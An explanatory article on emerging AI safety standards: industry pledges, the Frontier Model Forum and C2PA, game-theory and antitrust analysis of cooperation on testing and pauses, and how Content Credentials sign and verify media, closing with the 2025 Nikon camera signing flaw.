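# Industry standards for AI safety: shared rules for testing models and marking AI-generated content

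## What is a shared AI safety standard, and who writes them?

A standard is a shared, written way of doing something that different organisations can follow and others can check them against. Standards define paper sizes and web encryption, for example. AI safety has few standards, but since about 2023, AI developers, media companies, standards bodies and governments have been trying to write some. This work mainly covers testing models for dangerous capabilities and marking AI-generated content so that people and software can recognise it later.

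Safety evaluations test whether a model has a dangerous capability, behaves harmfully, or has safeguards that hold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) includes one example, the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity group SecureBio built. It has 322 questions about troubleshooting practical work with viruses, with original photographs and microscope images. A high score suggests that a model could help someone solve laboratory problems that would otherwise stop them. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI testing, uses "evaluation" to mean the complete process of measuring a model, including the test conditions and the grading as well as the questions. So two developers who use the same questions but give their models different tools have not run the same evaluation.

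Marking relies on two techniques. A watermark is a signal hidden in the content. An image generator, for instance, shifts the pixels in a pattern that viewers don't notice but a matching detector can find. A provenance record accompanies the file and describes where it came from and how it changed. A developer can use both. Amazon told the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute in New York, that it builds invisible watermarks into its image and video generation and, for its Canvas model, also adds metadata in the format of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). C2PA's signed records are called Content Credentials.

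### From a pledge to a conformance test

People use the word "standard" for documents that bind companies to very different degrees. For example, a company that runs an image generator and wants to be seen marking its output could adopt a strict standard or one that commits it to little.

The least a company can do is sign a pledge, a public promise about an aim. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), leading developers promised "robust mechanisms, including provenance and/or watermarking systems", for audio and visual content. The pledge sets no test that an image could fail, so any watermark would satisfy it, including one that no other company's software can read.

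In February 2023 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies together with campaigners and academics, issued *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023). The document recommended that toolmakers embed signals in what their tools produce, and it named the C2PA format as one way to do so. It describes good practice, but each company still picks its own method, and the Partnership stated that it would not audit or certify anyone.

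A technical specification sets out the method to use. C2PA's specification covers the file format, including how the bits of a credential are stored inside an image, and has separate requirements for tools that write credentials and tools that read them. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, anyone can implement it without joining the coalition or paying a licence fee. Two companies can then read each other's marks without coordinating, provided both have built their software correctly.

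That condition is why C2PA also runs a conformance programme, which checks whether products meet a specification. A maker signs a legal agreement and submits evidence. If the product passes, it goes on a public list, and the maker can obtain the certificate that leads other software to trust its signatures. As C2PA (2025) explained in a paper answering its critics, a valid credential shows that nobody has tampered with the record and that the signer is on a trusted list, but not that the record is true.

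Law can then make the practice mandatory. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic output in a machine-readable form. Such a law doesn't specify the technical method, but a code of practice can. This is a voluntary document that sets out how to meet a legal duty, and regulators accept following it as one way to comply.

Marking went through these stages out of order. C2PA released the first version of its specification in January 2022, a year before the Partnership's guidance and eighteen months before the White House pledge. So in 2023 companies promised, in loose terms, to develop something that already had a detailed specification. The conformance programme came last, and C2PA still described it as "recently established" in September 2025.

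Testing standards were much less developed at that date, when marking already had a list of approved products. In the same month, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) responded to a testing standard that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had only outlined. The Forum asked for a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose models, because practices for testing narrower systems did not cover their risks.

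### The bodies that write them

An industry consortium is a body that companies fund and run to agree on common practices or specifications. The Frontier Model Forum is the clearest example in AI testing. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its 2025 report lists six board members, all employees of those companies and several from policy departments. To join, a firm must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, which rules out university laboratories and consumer groups. The Forum is small, with operating revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year.

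C2PA is a consortium too. It is a project of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects, and it describes itself as a "standards defining organization". It does define specifications, but it works differently from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, which is a formal standards body. ISO's national members, which are countries' standards institutes, vote on its standards, even when company engineers have done much of the drafting. CEN and CENELEC do the same job for Europe.

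A multi-stakeholder partnership gives companies' critics a say. The Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* lists OpenAI and Google as partners, alongside the American Civil Liberties Union, UNICEF and the Associated Press. Charitable contributions from foundations and companies fund the work. A body this broad can describe good practice with some credibility, but it is poorly placed to settle technical details such as how many bytes a signature should take up.

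Government institutes bring scientific staff and public money, but they usually can't require anyone to follow a standard. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Department of Commerce and works with NIST on voluntary standards. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI in Focus Opportunities Risks and Governance* (2026) summarises a panel at which CAISI's acting director, Austin Mayron, described a new initiative on standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Institutes also work across borders. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its first shared guidance, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), is for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test developers'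 models.

| Body | Founded | Members | Main output | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | 2016 | More than 150 companies, nonprofits, universities and media groups | Guidance and case studies | None; no audits or certificates |
| C2PA | 2021 | Technology, camera and media companies | Content Credentials specification | Can keep a product off its conforming list |
| Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | Six AI developers (December 2025) | Reports on testing and safeguards | None beyond its entry criteria |
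| MLCommons | 2020 | Companies and universities | Shared benchmarks, including one for safety | None |
| AI Evaluator Forum | 2025 | Independent evaluation organisations | A standard for independent evaluations | None |
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | 2017 | National standards bodies | International AI standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI in an organisation | None, unless a law or contract requires the standard |
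| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | 2021 | European national standards bodies | Standards to support the EU AI Act | None itself; EU law can attach legal weight to its standards |
| CAISI | 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute; renamed 2025 | US government staff | Voluntary standards and model testing | None over companies that decline |

C2PA's sanction is the only one in the table that a body can apply by itself. The sanction is to leave a product off a list, and its effect depends on whether any software reads that list.

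### The Partnership on AI and its synthetic media framework

The Partnership spent a year drafting its framework with more than 50 organisations. The recommendations are for those who build generative tools, create content with them, or distribute that content. They also distinguish between two kinds of disclosure that people tend to confuse in public debate. Direct disclosure is something the audience sees or hears, such as a label or a spoken notice. Indirect disclosure is embedded in the file for software to read.

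The Partnership announced the launch in *Industry Leaders and Advocates Launch Framework for Responsible Use of AI-Generated Media*. The ten organisations that signed at the launch were Adobe, the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada, the dating app Bumble, OpenAI, TikTok, the human rights group WITNESS, and the startups Synthesia, D-ID and Respeecher. The number of supporters later rose to 18, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. On the website for *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, the Partnership compares the document to a constitution rather than a set of laws. The one firm requirement was that supporters publish a case study of how they had applied the document.

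All 18 delivered. The first batch, which the Partnership analysed in *From Principles to Practices* (2024), includes cases from the BBC and CBC News. The BBC used AI to alter people's faces in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous to hide their identities, and told viewers so in the narration and captions. CBC News considered using AI to hide a source's identity but decided against it, partly because it thought its audience did not yet understand the technology. Both broadcasters had signed the same framework and could defend their choices under it. That is reasonable for an ethical guideline, but it means that a viewer who knows a newsroom has signed still knows little about what it will do.

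Companies that have to detect AI content made with other firms' tools wanted tighter standards. Bumble, which has to spot fake profile pictures, wrote that the C2PA standard would solve the detection problems it had described if the whole industry supported it. TikTok wrote that more watermarking and provenance data from toolmakers would help it detect and label AI content.

A second batch of cases, in November 2024, dealt with labels. Meta expected AI to play some part in most online content before long, at which point a "made with AI" label would barely distinguish one piece of content from another. The Partnership's *Towards Responsible AI Content* therefore called for a better definition of a material edit, one that changes what the content means. It also showed why the definition is hard to write, since colour correction is normally trivial, but not when someone uses it to change a politician's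 skin colour. The question was still open when the exercise ended. *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2025), which drew closing recommendations from all the cases, still called for industry-wide thresholds for material edits.

The case studies are better evidence of what companies find difficult than of what they do, because supporters wrote their own, chose their own subjects and varied a good deal in how much they disclosed. The Partnership acknowledged the charge that technology companies promote voluntary governance to hold off regulation, and said it was "often true."

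The Partnership on AI's recent work has moved towards AI agents and towards measuring whether commitments produce results. In July 2026 it announced a Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations will document their work, and an annual report to assess the results (Partnership on AI, 2026). Its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, said that the field has enough principles but lacks proof. The hub will open to the public in spring 2027. Because organisations will supply their own entries, the annual report will improve on the case studies only if the entries are checked thoroughly.

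### The White House and Seoul commitments

Governments brokered the two best-known pledges. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments at the White House, and eight more companies joined that September.

On testing, the companies committed to red-teaming, in which their own staff and outsiders would deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour or dangerous abilities out of a model. The tests would cover areas including biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, the control of physical systems, and a model's ability to copy itself. The companies would publish their evaluations, leaving out anything too dangerous to disclose. They also promised to set up or join a forum for shared safety standards, and the Frontier Model Forum appeared within days. The same document describes safety evaluation as "an open area of scientific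 inquiry", so the companies were promising to run tests before anyone knew how to standardise them.

The marking commitment was in some ways more exact. The mark had to identify the service or model that made the content, but not the user. Each company would offer a tool for checking whether content came from its own system, so a person with a suspicious picture would have to try one company's checker after another. The commitment did not cover text. It also did not cover any model then on the market, because where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to those more powerful than any already released. The document lists GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 2 among the models that new ones must exceed. On the day of the announcement, the Associated Press reported in a story carried by PBS News, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*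 (2023), that some of the pledges involved outside oversight but did not detail who would do the auditing.

Ten months later the British and South Korean governments announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The sixteen companies that first signed were a more international group, including Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. Marking was reduced to one clause in a list of existing best practices. In the copy held by AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, the clause covers mechanisms that let users understand whether audio or visual content is AI-generated, but doesn't mention watermarks or provenance.

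Most of the remaining commitments concerned testing. Each company agreed to assess its models before deployment and, where appropriate, during training. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and explain how it had chosen them. If no safeguard could keep a model below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy it. Each also agreed to publish a safety framework describing all this before the next summit, in France in February 2025. This went well beyond the White House text, under which a company could find a dangerous capability, report it and release the model anyway. But each company would define its own thresholds, with input from governments and others it trusted, so all sixteen could choose different ones and still keep the pledge. The commitments also included no common test for measuring a model against the thresholds.

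## Why would rival AI developers agree on safety standards?

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments have several reasons to accept shared rules, even though they compete for the same customers and any such rule limits their freedom.

One reason is that developers fear losing business if they are more careful than their rivals. A developer that spends an extra two months testing a model gives its rivals two months to win over its customers. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, calls the likely result a race to the bottom, in which each company expects to do better by cutting corners even though every company would be better off if they all took care. If everyone follows the same standard, careful firms no longer fall behind. Staff at these companies see the problem too. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers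 asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

Developers also have a more ordinary motive, which is to save money. If six developers each build their own test of a model's virology skills, together they pay for much the same test six times. Felstead adds that pooling computing power for safety work would especially help smaller developers.

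Standards can also reassure buyers. A hospital choosing a model can't easily check developers' safety claims, but a shared test lets it compare models' results. In principle, an insurer could use the same results when setting a premium.

Developers may also agree on standards to influence regulation. Legislators may decide they don't need a law if the industry already has rules, and the Partnership on AI has conceded that companies often promote voluntary governance for this reason. Legislators may instead copy the industry's rules, which suits the companies that wrote them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that the company welcomed a federal framework with "consistent safety requirements", according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

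The last motive, making products work together, applies mostly to marking. A mark is useful only if other companies' software can read it, and it becomes more useful as more programs can. Economists call this a network effect.

Only some of these motives lead to agreements that firms would keep without outside enforcement. Two simple games show the difference, using made-up numbers where higher is better for the firm.

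### Choosing a marking format

Two firms each have their own format for marking AI-generated images. Firm 1 prefers format A and Firm 2 prefers format B, but if they choose different formats, both lose because neither firm's software can read the other's marks. Each cell gives Firm 1's payoff, then Firm 2's.

| | Firm 2 uses A | Firm 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 uses A** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Firm 1 uses B** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

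Suppose the two firms agree on standard A. Firm 2 would have preferred B, but if it switches alone, its payoff falls from 2 to 1. If Firm 1 switches alone, its payoff falls from 3 to 1. Neither gains by breaking the agreement, so nobody has to enforce it. The same is true if they agree on B. Game theorists call this kind of outcome a Nash equilibrium.

The hard part is agreeing on one format. If the firms can't talk and each chooses at random, in equilibrium each picks its own format two times out of three. They then match with probability 4/9, and each can expect about 1.67 points. That is less than the 2 points a firm gets when both use its rival's format. So both firms gain from meeting to agree on a format, even the firm that gives up its own.

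*Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares such meetings with market leadership, in which one firm commits to a standard and the others follow. It finds that a committee is more likely to produce agreement but takes longer. C2PA is a committee in this sense. Developers can also avoid choosing a single format for marking content. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists "multi-homing", or supporting several formats at once, as one route to compatibility. An image generator can do this fairly easily, since one file can carry more than one mark. Disagreement would then do less harm than the table suggests, provided that the software checking the image can read at least one of the marks.

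The payoffs also assume that the firms are equally strong. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, modelled products that become more valuable to each buyer as more people use compatible ones. In their model, firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to resist compatibility, and smaller firms tend to want it. For example, Firm 1 in the format game might be so big that it gets 2.5 points, not 1, when the formats differ. It would then rather use A alone than accept B for 2 points, so A would be the only stable agreement.

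Stability also has a drawback, because an industry can get stuck with an inferior standard when a better one is available. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) shows that this can't happen if firms have the same preferences and know everything relevant about each other, because they all switch together. But when each firm is unsure whether the others want to switch, all of them may wait, even though all would gain from switching. Companies that have built C2PA's format into cameras and editing software could face this problem if someone designs a better format.

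### Paying for safety tests

In the second game, the firms decide whether to run safety tests. Both would prefer that everyone test, because an accident at either firm would hurt both. But a firm that skips the tests saves money and releases its model sooner.

| | Firm 2 tests | Firm 2 skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Firm 1 skips** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Firm 2 tests, Firm 1 gets 3 points by testing and 4 by skipping the tests. If Firm 2 skips them, Firm 1 gets 1 point by testing and 2 by skipping. Whatever Firm 2 does, Firm 1 does better by skipping, and the same is true for Firm 2. Both therefore skip and get 2 points each, though each would get 3 if both tested. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to AI developers.

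Both firms are still tempted to skip testing after they sign a promise to test, because the promise doesn't change the payoffs in the table. A penalty of more than 1 point, through fines or lost contracts, would make testing the better choice whatever the other firm does. If a monitor catches only one skipped test in four, the penalty has to exceed 4 points to have the same effect.

Firms that meet repeatedly may cooperate without a formal penalty. Suppose they face this choice with every new model, can see what the other did last time, and will permanently stop cooperating if the other cheats. Cheating then earns a firm 1 point more now (4 instead of 3) but 1 point less in every later round (2 instead of 3). If a firm values each round at a fraction *d* of the round before, those losses are worth *d*/(1 − *d*) today. Cooperation holds when that is at least 1, so *d* must be at least one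 half. A developer that believes the next model could decide the race won't value later rounds that highly.

Companies' statements about pausing development fit this game, since a pause is a precaution like testing, but much more expensive. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called for a six-month pause in training. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. In 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that pausing alone would only "change who the front-runner is". A firm in the testing game would take the same position if it preferred 3 points to 2 but didn't want to end up with 1.

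When a company expects to suffer from a danger itself, its own interest can be enough to make it act without an agreement, and the testing game no longer describes its position. For example, Axios reported that Altman said a security breach involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

### What the games predict, and where they fit badly

If the game-theory models are roughly right, companies should agree on marking formats more easily than on safety testing. Up to 2025, standards for marking were years ahead of those for testing, which fits this prediction. But this is weak support, because marking was also an easier technical problem. Engineers knew how to digitally sign a file long before anyone knew how to measure whether a model could help someone make a virus.

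Developers will probably agree on written methods for testing models and marking content well before they reliably follow them. Agreeing on which questions belong in a virology test makes results comparable, and a developer gains little by using an unusual method. But a developer may still be tempted to run the test less thoroughly, or to release a model that does badly. Similarly, companies may easily agree on a format for marking AI-generated images but be tempted to leave some unmarked if customers prefer them that way.

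The models leave out several things that matter for AI. They include only two firms, whereas sixteen signed the Seoul commitments and others did not. One firm that stays out can undo much of what the rest achieve, especially if it releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. Anthropic's conditions for a pause therefore include participation by well-resourced developers in several countries.

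The network effect in marking is also weaker than in the standard examples. People who buy a telephone benefit when more people have one. When an image generator marks its output, much of the benefit goes to strangers who later come across the image, and a customer who wants to deceive them would prefer no mark. Buyers of an image generator might therefore pay nothing extra for a widely readable mark, unlike the buyers in Katz and Shapiro's model, who pay more for a bigger network.

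The testing game overstates the temptation to skip testing and understates the harm that skipping it could do. Developers learn useful things from testing their own models, so few would skip it entirely. They are more likely to be tempted to test less or faster, which is harder for outsiders to detect. The payoffs count only what happens to the firms. If neither tests, the table gives them 2 points each but leaves out the public, who would bear most of the harm from a serious accident.

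### What competition law lets rivals agree on

The testing game needs monitoring and penalties. Competitors who arrange these among themselves may break competition law, which Americans call antitrust law.

The main US rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead's 2025 paper explains that courts usually apply a "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. A few kinds of agreement, including those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are illegal per se, which means that courts don't consider any justification for them.

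Most cooperation on test methods looks safe under antitrust law. Felstead thinks developers are unlikely to raise serious concerns by sharing incident reports or by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 also gives some protection. It requires courts to judge research joint ventures and standards bodies under the rule of reason. Those that notify the authorities can limit any damages they owe to the actual loss, instead of the usual three times that amount. Felstead thinks that designing red-teaming methods together or exchanging technical benchmarks would probably qualify for the Act's protection.

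Companies can also share information about threats, if they leave out their commercial plans. Release dates and prices are the obvious risks, because rivals who know each other's can stop competing without making a deal. Access to an unreleased model might reveal the same information. The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, though Felstead found few public details of how it works. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argued in August 2026 that US companies were still not working together against distillation, in which one developer trains its model on the outputs of another's.

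An agreement to delay releases is much riskier, because it limits output. Felstead works through a scheme that the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it, other developers hear about it and pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the model meets set safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange this:

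| Arrangement | Likely position under US law |
|---|---|
| Each company decides alone whether to pause | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| The companies sign a contract to pause | High risk of being illegal per se |
| Each company contracts with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses | Still risky, since one firm's failed test halts another's work, but easier to defend |
| A law requires the pause | No violation |

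The Seoul commitments are close to the first row because each company sets its own thresholds. This makes them weak as a common standard but easier to defend in court.

Companies can't count on safety as a defense in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient about AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But he points out that, however carefully a pause is drafted, a plaintiff would use the commitments, verification and consequences for defectors that make it hold to prove that the companies had an agreement.

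A lawsuit filed in September 2026 could test this. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Within a week, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued, claiming that the exchange amounted to an illegal deal. Huamani (2026) reported that the plaintiffs object only to the companies agreeing to slow down, not to a company deciding to do so on its own, which is the same distinction Felstead draws.

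### Guidance and proposed exemptions

US companies have had little official guidance on how far competitors can legally cooperate. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published guidelines on the subject in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. The old "safety zones" would have helped the largest developers little, because they covered only partners with a combined market share of no more than 20%, or joint research that had at least three independent rivals. The agencies asked for comments on new guidance in February 2026, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to include safe harbours for AI safety and security work. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

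Europe's general rules on standards are clearer. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard is normally acceptable if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and access to the standard is on fair terms. An open marking specification can meet those conditions fairly easily, but a binding agreement to hold back models can't, because compliance is mandatory.

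Some members of Congress want to go further than guidance. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks introduced in July, would create two exemptions. Companies could share information about serious AI security risks, including weapons development, attacks on infrastructure and loss of human control. They could also agree to delay or limit a model's development or release without the Justice Department's approval, if they first told the department in writing what the risk was and how far the restriction would go. In court, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely to address the risk. The Attorney General could still seek to stop an arrangement that was likely to increase overall risk.

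The bill would remove the legal obstacle to a pause, but it wouldn't solve the testing game. It provides no inspector and no penalty for a company that secretly resumes work, so the companies would have to include both in their own agreement. The bill also wouldn't help with marking AI-generated content, because its list of risks doesn't include deceptive media.

Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But antitrust experts were still debating whether there should be an exemption when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, polled them in November for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption and wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned of a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under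 color of safety justifications".

The Trump administration has been hostile to AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving a personal opinion, but the administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The suspicion is reasonable, since a company could ask for the same exemption whether it wanted to protect its lead or feared an accident.

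Developers may be able to cooperate a good deal on safety without Congress. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that a US state could authorise the cooperation. Miller's legal commentary, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, finds that existing law allows more coordination than the argument over an antitrust waiver suggests. Altman also said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. One of the Chamber's experts thought that a standard-setting organisation might deal with safety concerns under current law. That is plausible for test methods, but much less so for an agreement on when to release a model.

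## How do Content Credentials record where a file came from?

C2PA's Content Credentials are the main marking format that rival companies have agreed on so far. Suppose someone asks an AI image generator for a picture of a flooded street, and the generator's maker has adopted the format.

### Writing the record

The generator first writes a set of statements about the picture, which the specification calls assertions. C2PA defines 20 standard types and lets companies add their own, but only two are required. One lists the tool's actions, in this case creating the picture with AI. The other ties the record to this picture. The generator may also include a thumbnail or the user's prompt.

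A hash ties the record to the file. A hash function is a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single pixel gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second picture with the same string. When calculating the hash, the generator has to leave out the part of the file where the record will go, because adding the record would otherwise change the hash.

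Next the generator creates a claim, which refers to all the assertions, and signs it. A digital signature depends on two linked numbers called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the claim. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this claim, but it doesn't help them forge a signature.

A public key doesn't show who owns it, so the signer attaches a certificate in which an organisation called a certificate authority vouches that the key belongs to, say, the generator's maker. C2PA uses X.509 certificates, the type that web browsers check when they connect to a bank's website, because it preferred proven technology.

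The assertions, claim and signature together make up a manifest, which the generator embeds in the image file. The generator can also send a hash to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed note of the time. Certificates expire, but the time stamp lets people confirm years later that the certificate was still valid when the generator signed. According to C2PA's specification, *Content Credentials* (2026), this is how a record can stay valid indefinitely.

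### Checking the record

Someone who finds the picture of the flooded street online can open the file in a validator, a program or website that reads credentials. The validator uses the public key to check the signature on the claim. It traces the certificate back to the authority that issued it and looks for that authority on C2PA's trust list. It also recalculates the hashes of the assertions and the picture, and compares them with those in the record.

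Each of these checks blocks a different forgery. If a forger edited the assertion about AI to pass the picture off as a photograph, the assertion's hash would no longer match the one in the claim. If they corrected the hash in the claim, the signature would fail. They could sign the altered claim with their own key, but their certificate wouldn't lead back to the trust list. Moving the untouched record to another picture would fail too, because that picture has a different hash. Ordinary photo metadata has no such protection, and *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) classes metadata that is easy to edit as "non-secure provenance".

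A forger who can get a trusted tool to sign a manifest is harder to stop. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes re-signing attacks, in which someone removes a file's manifest and attaches a new one with different assertions. The new signature can be valid even though the assertions are false.

A valid credential can also mislead people even when every assertion in it is true. If a photographer points a C2PA camera at a screen showing an AI-generated image of a flood, the camera signs a genuine photograph of a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* therefore offers a 3D check to distinguish a real subject from a flat image. No such check can establish whether the photographer staged the scene or whether a caption names the right town.

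### When someone edits or copies the image

Suppose a designer opens the picture of the flooded street in an editor that conforms to the specification, removes a car and exports the result. The pixels have changed, so the original hash no longer matches. The editor writes a second manifest with a new hash and its own signature, and lists the original picture as an "ingredient". It keeps the first manifest and records whether it was valid when the designer opened the file. If the designer pastes in a boat from another picture, that picture becomes an ingredient too. A validator checks the image against the newest manifest and can display the older ones as the image's history. C2PA recommends adding manifests only at significant moments, such as an export, because signing takes effort and a long chain is harder to check.

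If an editing program that doesn't conform to the standard copies the old manifest into the new file, the hash won't match and the validator will report a problem. The report will be the same whether the designer adjusted the brightness or added a body to the water. If the program discards the manifest, the new file has no credential. A conforming tool can start a new record later, but it can't reconstruct the missing step, so anyone checking the file has to rely on the latest signer.

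A screenshot normally loses the record too, because it is a new file containing only what appeared on the screen. C2PA acknowledges that its design does not protect against complete removal of a manifest. Many websites also discard manifests when users upload pictures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore treats a credential as evidence when it is present but draws no conclusion when it is missing, since the image could be an old family photograph or a recent deepfake.

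C2PA's remedy is for the generator's maker to keep a copy of the manifest in an online repository. The specification calls the hash a hard binding because it matches only one exact version of the content. A soft binding is a looser link that can survive resizing or compression. It can be an invisible watermark that carries an identifying number, or a fingerprint, which is a summary of the picture's features that stays much the same across near-identical copies. A validator that finds no manifest in the file can use the watermark or fingerprint to look up the stored copy. This could reveal that AI made the image of the flooded street even if only a screenshot is left.

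Soft bindings are less certain than hashes because different pictures can have similar fingerprints, so C2PA recommends that a person review any match. An attacker can also design a picture to match somebody else's record, which *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* calls a soft-binding collision. The system is optional, and C2PA runs no central repository. In September 2025 its members were still discussing how a validator should find the right repository to search. They had agreed on a way to list and name watermarking methods, but each company could choose its own method.

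### Who controls the specification and the trust list

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the image-verification company Truepic founded C2PA in February 2021 and sat on the steering committee that governs the coalition. C2PA's *News* lists the companies that joined the committee later: Twitter in 2021, Sony in 2022, the advertising group Publicis in 2023, and Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon in 2024. OpenAI announced its move on 7 May 2024 in *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online*, though some press reports imply that it joined in 2026. The committee had 11 members in September 2025, so at least two of these 13 had left by then. In July 2026 C2PA (2026) announced that TikTok, previously an ordinary member, had joined the committee.

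A technical working group, open to every member, writes the specification and decides by consensus. Version 2.3, which C2PA (2026) announced in February 2026, extended credentials to plain text files and live video. A live broadcast has no finished file to hash, so the specification allows it to be checked segment by segment. Version 2.4 followed in April.

Control over the trust list matters to a company that wants its credentials accepted. C2PA first used an interim list of certificates, then replaced it with an official list under the conformance programme. The programme opened in June 2025, although C2PA has since given the launch date as late 2025. Certificate authorities must meet a published policy to join the official list, and can then issue certificates to products that pass the programme. Each certificate records a security level, based on evidence about how well the product protects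 its signing key and the content.

On 1 January 2026 C2PA froze the interim list. It still accepts the certificates on the list until they expire, and anything signed while they were valid will stay valid under the old rules. C2PA has asked makers of validators to distinguish these credentials from ones issued under the new system. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, documentation from an Adobe-led project that supports the format, C2PA's Verify website was still using the interim list after the freeze. The site might therefore not have recognised a company that had met the new programme's requirements but had no older certificate.

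The specification is not yet an ISO standard. In January 2025, the U.S. Department of Defense's *CSI Content Credentials*, guidance from American and allied security agencies, said it was on a fast track to become ISO 22144. ISO's *Authenticity of Information* listed the draft as out for consultation with ISO's members, and ASIS&T's *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information* said a positive vote would lead to publication. But in July 2026, *Authenticity of information*, a page from Germany's standards institute, DIN, still listed it as a project, with the code for a committee draft. That stage normally comes before the one the specification had reached in January 2025, so ISO may have sent it back for more work. Companies can already use the specification, but governments can't yet cite it as an international standard in their rules.

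### The Nikon flaw

A system that depends on certificates needs a way to cancel them when something goes wrong. A camera flaw in 2025 showed how well C2PA could do this. On 27 August, Nikon released firmware that let Z6III owners load a certificate onto the camera and sign their photographs. Within about a week, a photographer, Adam Horshack, found that the camera would also sign images it hadn't taken.

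The weakness was in the multiple exposure mode, which blends several shots into one picture. Horshack used it to get a signature on a picture that came mostly from a camera without credentials. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reports that Nikon suspended the service on 5 September. Horshack then generated an AI picture of a pug flying an airliner, converted it to Nikon's own file format and used the same mode to make the camera sign an exact digital copy of it.

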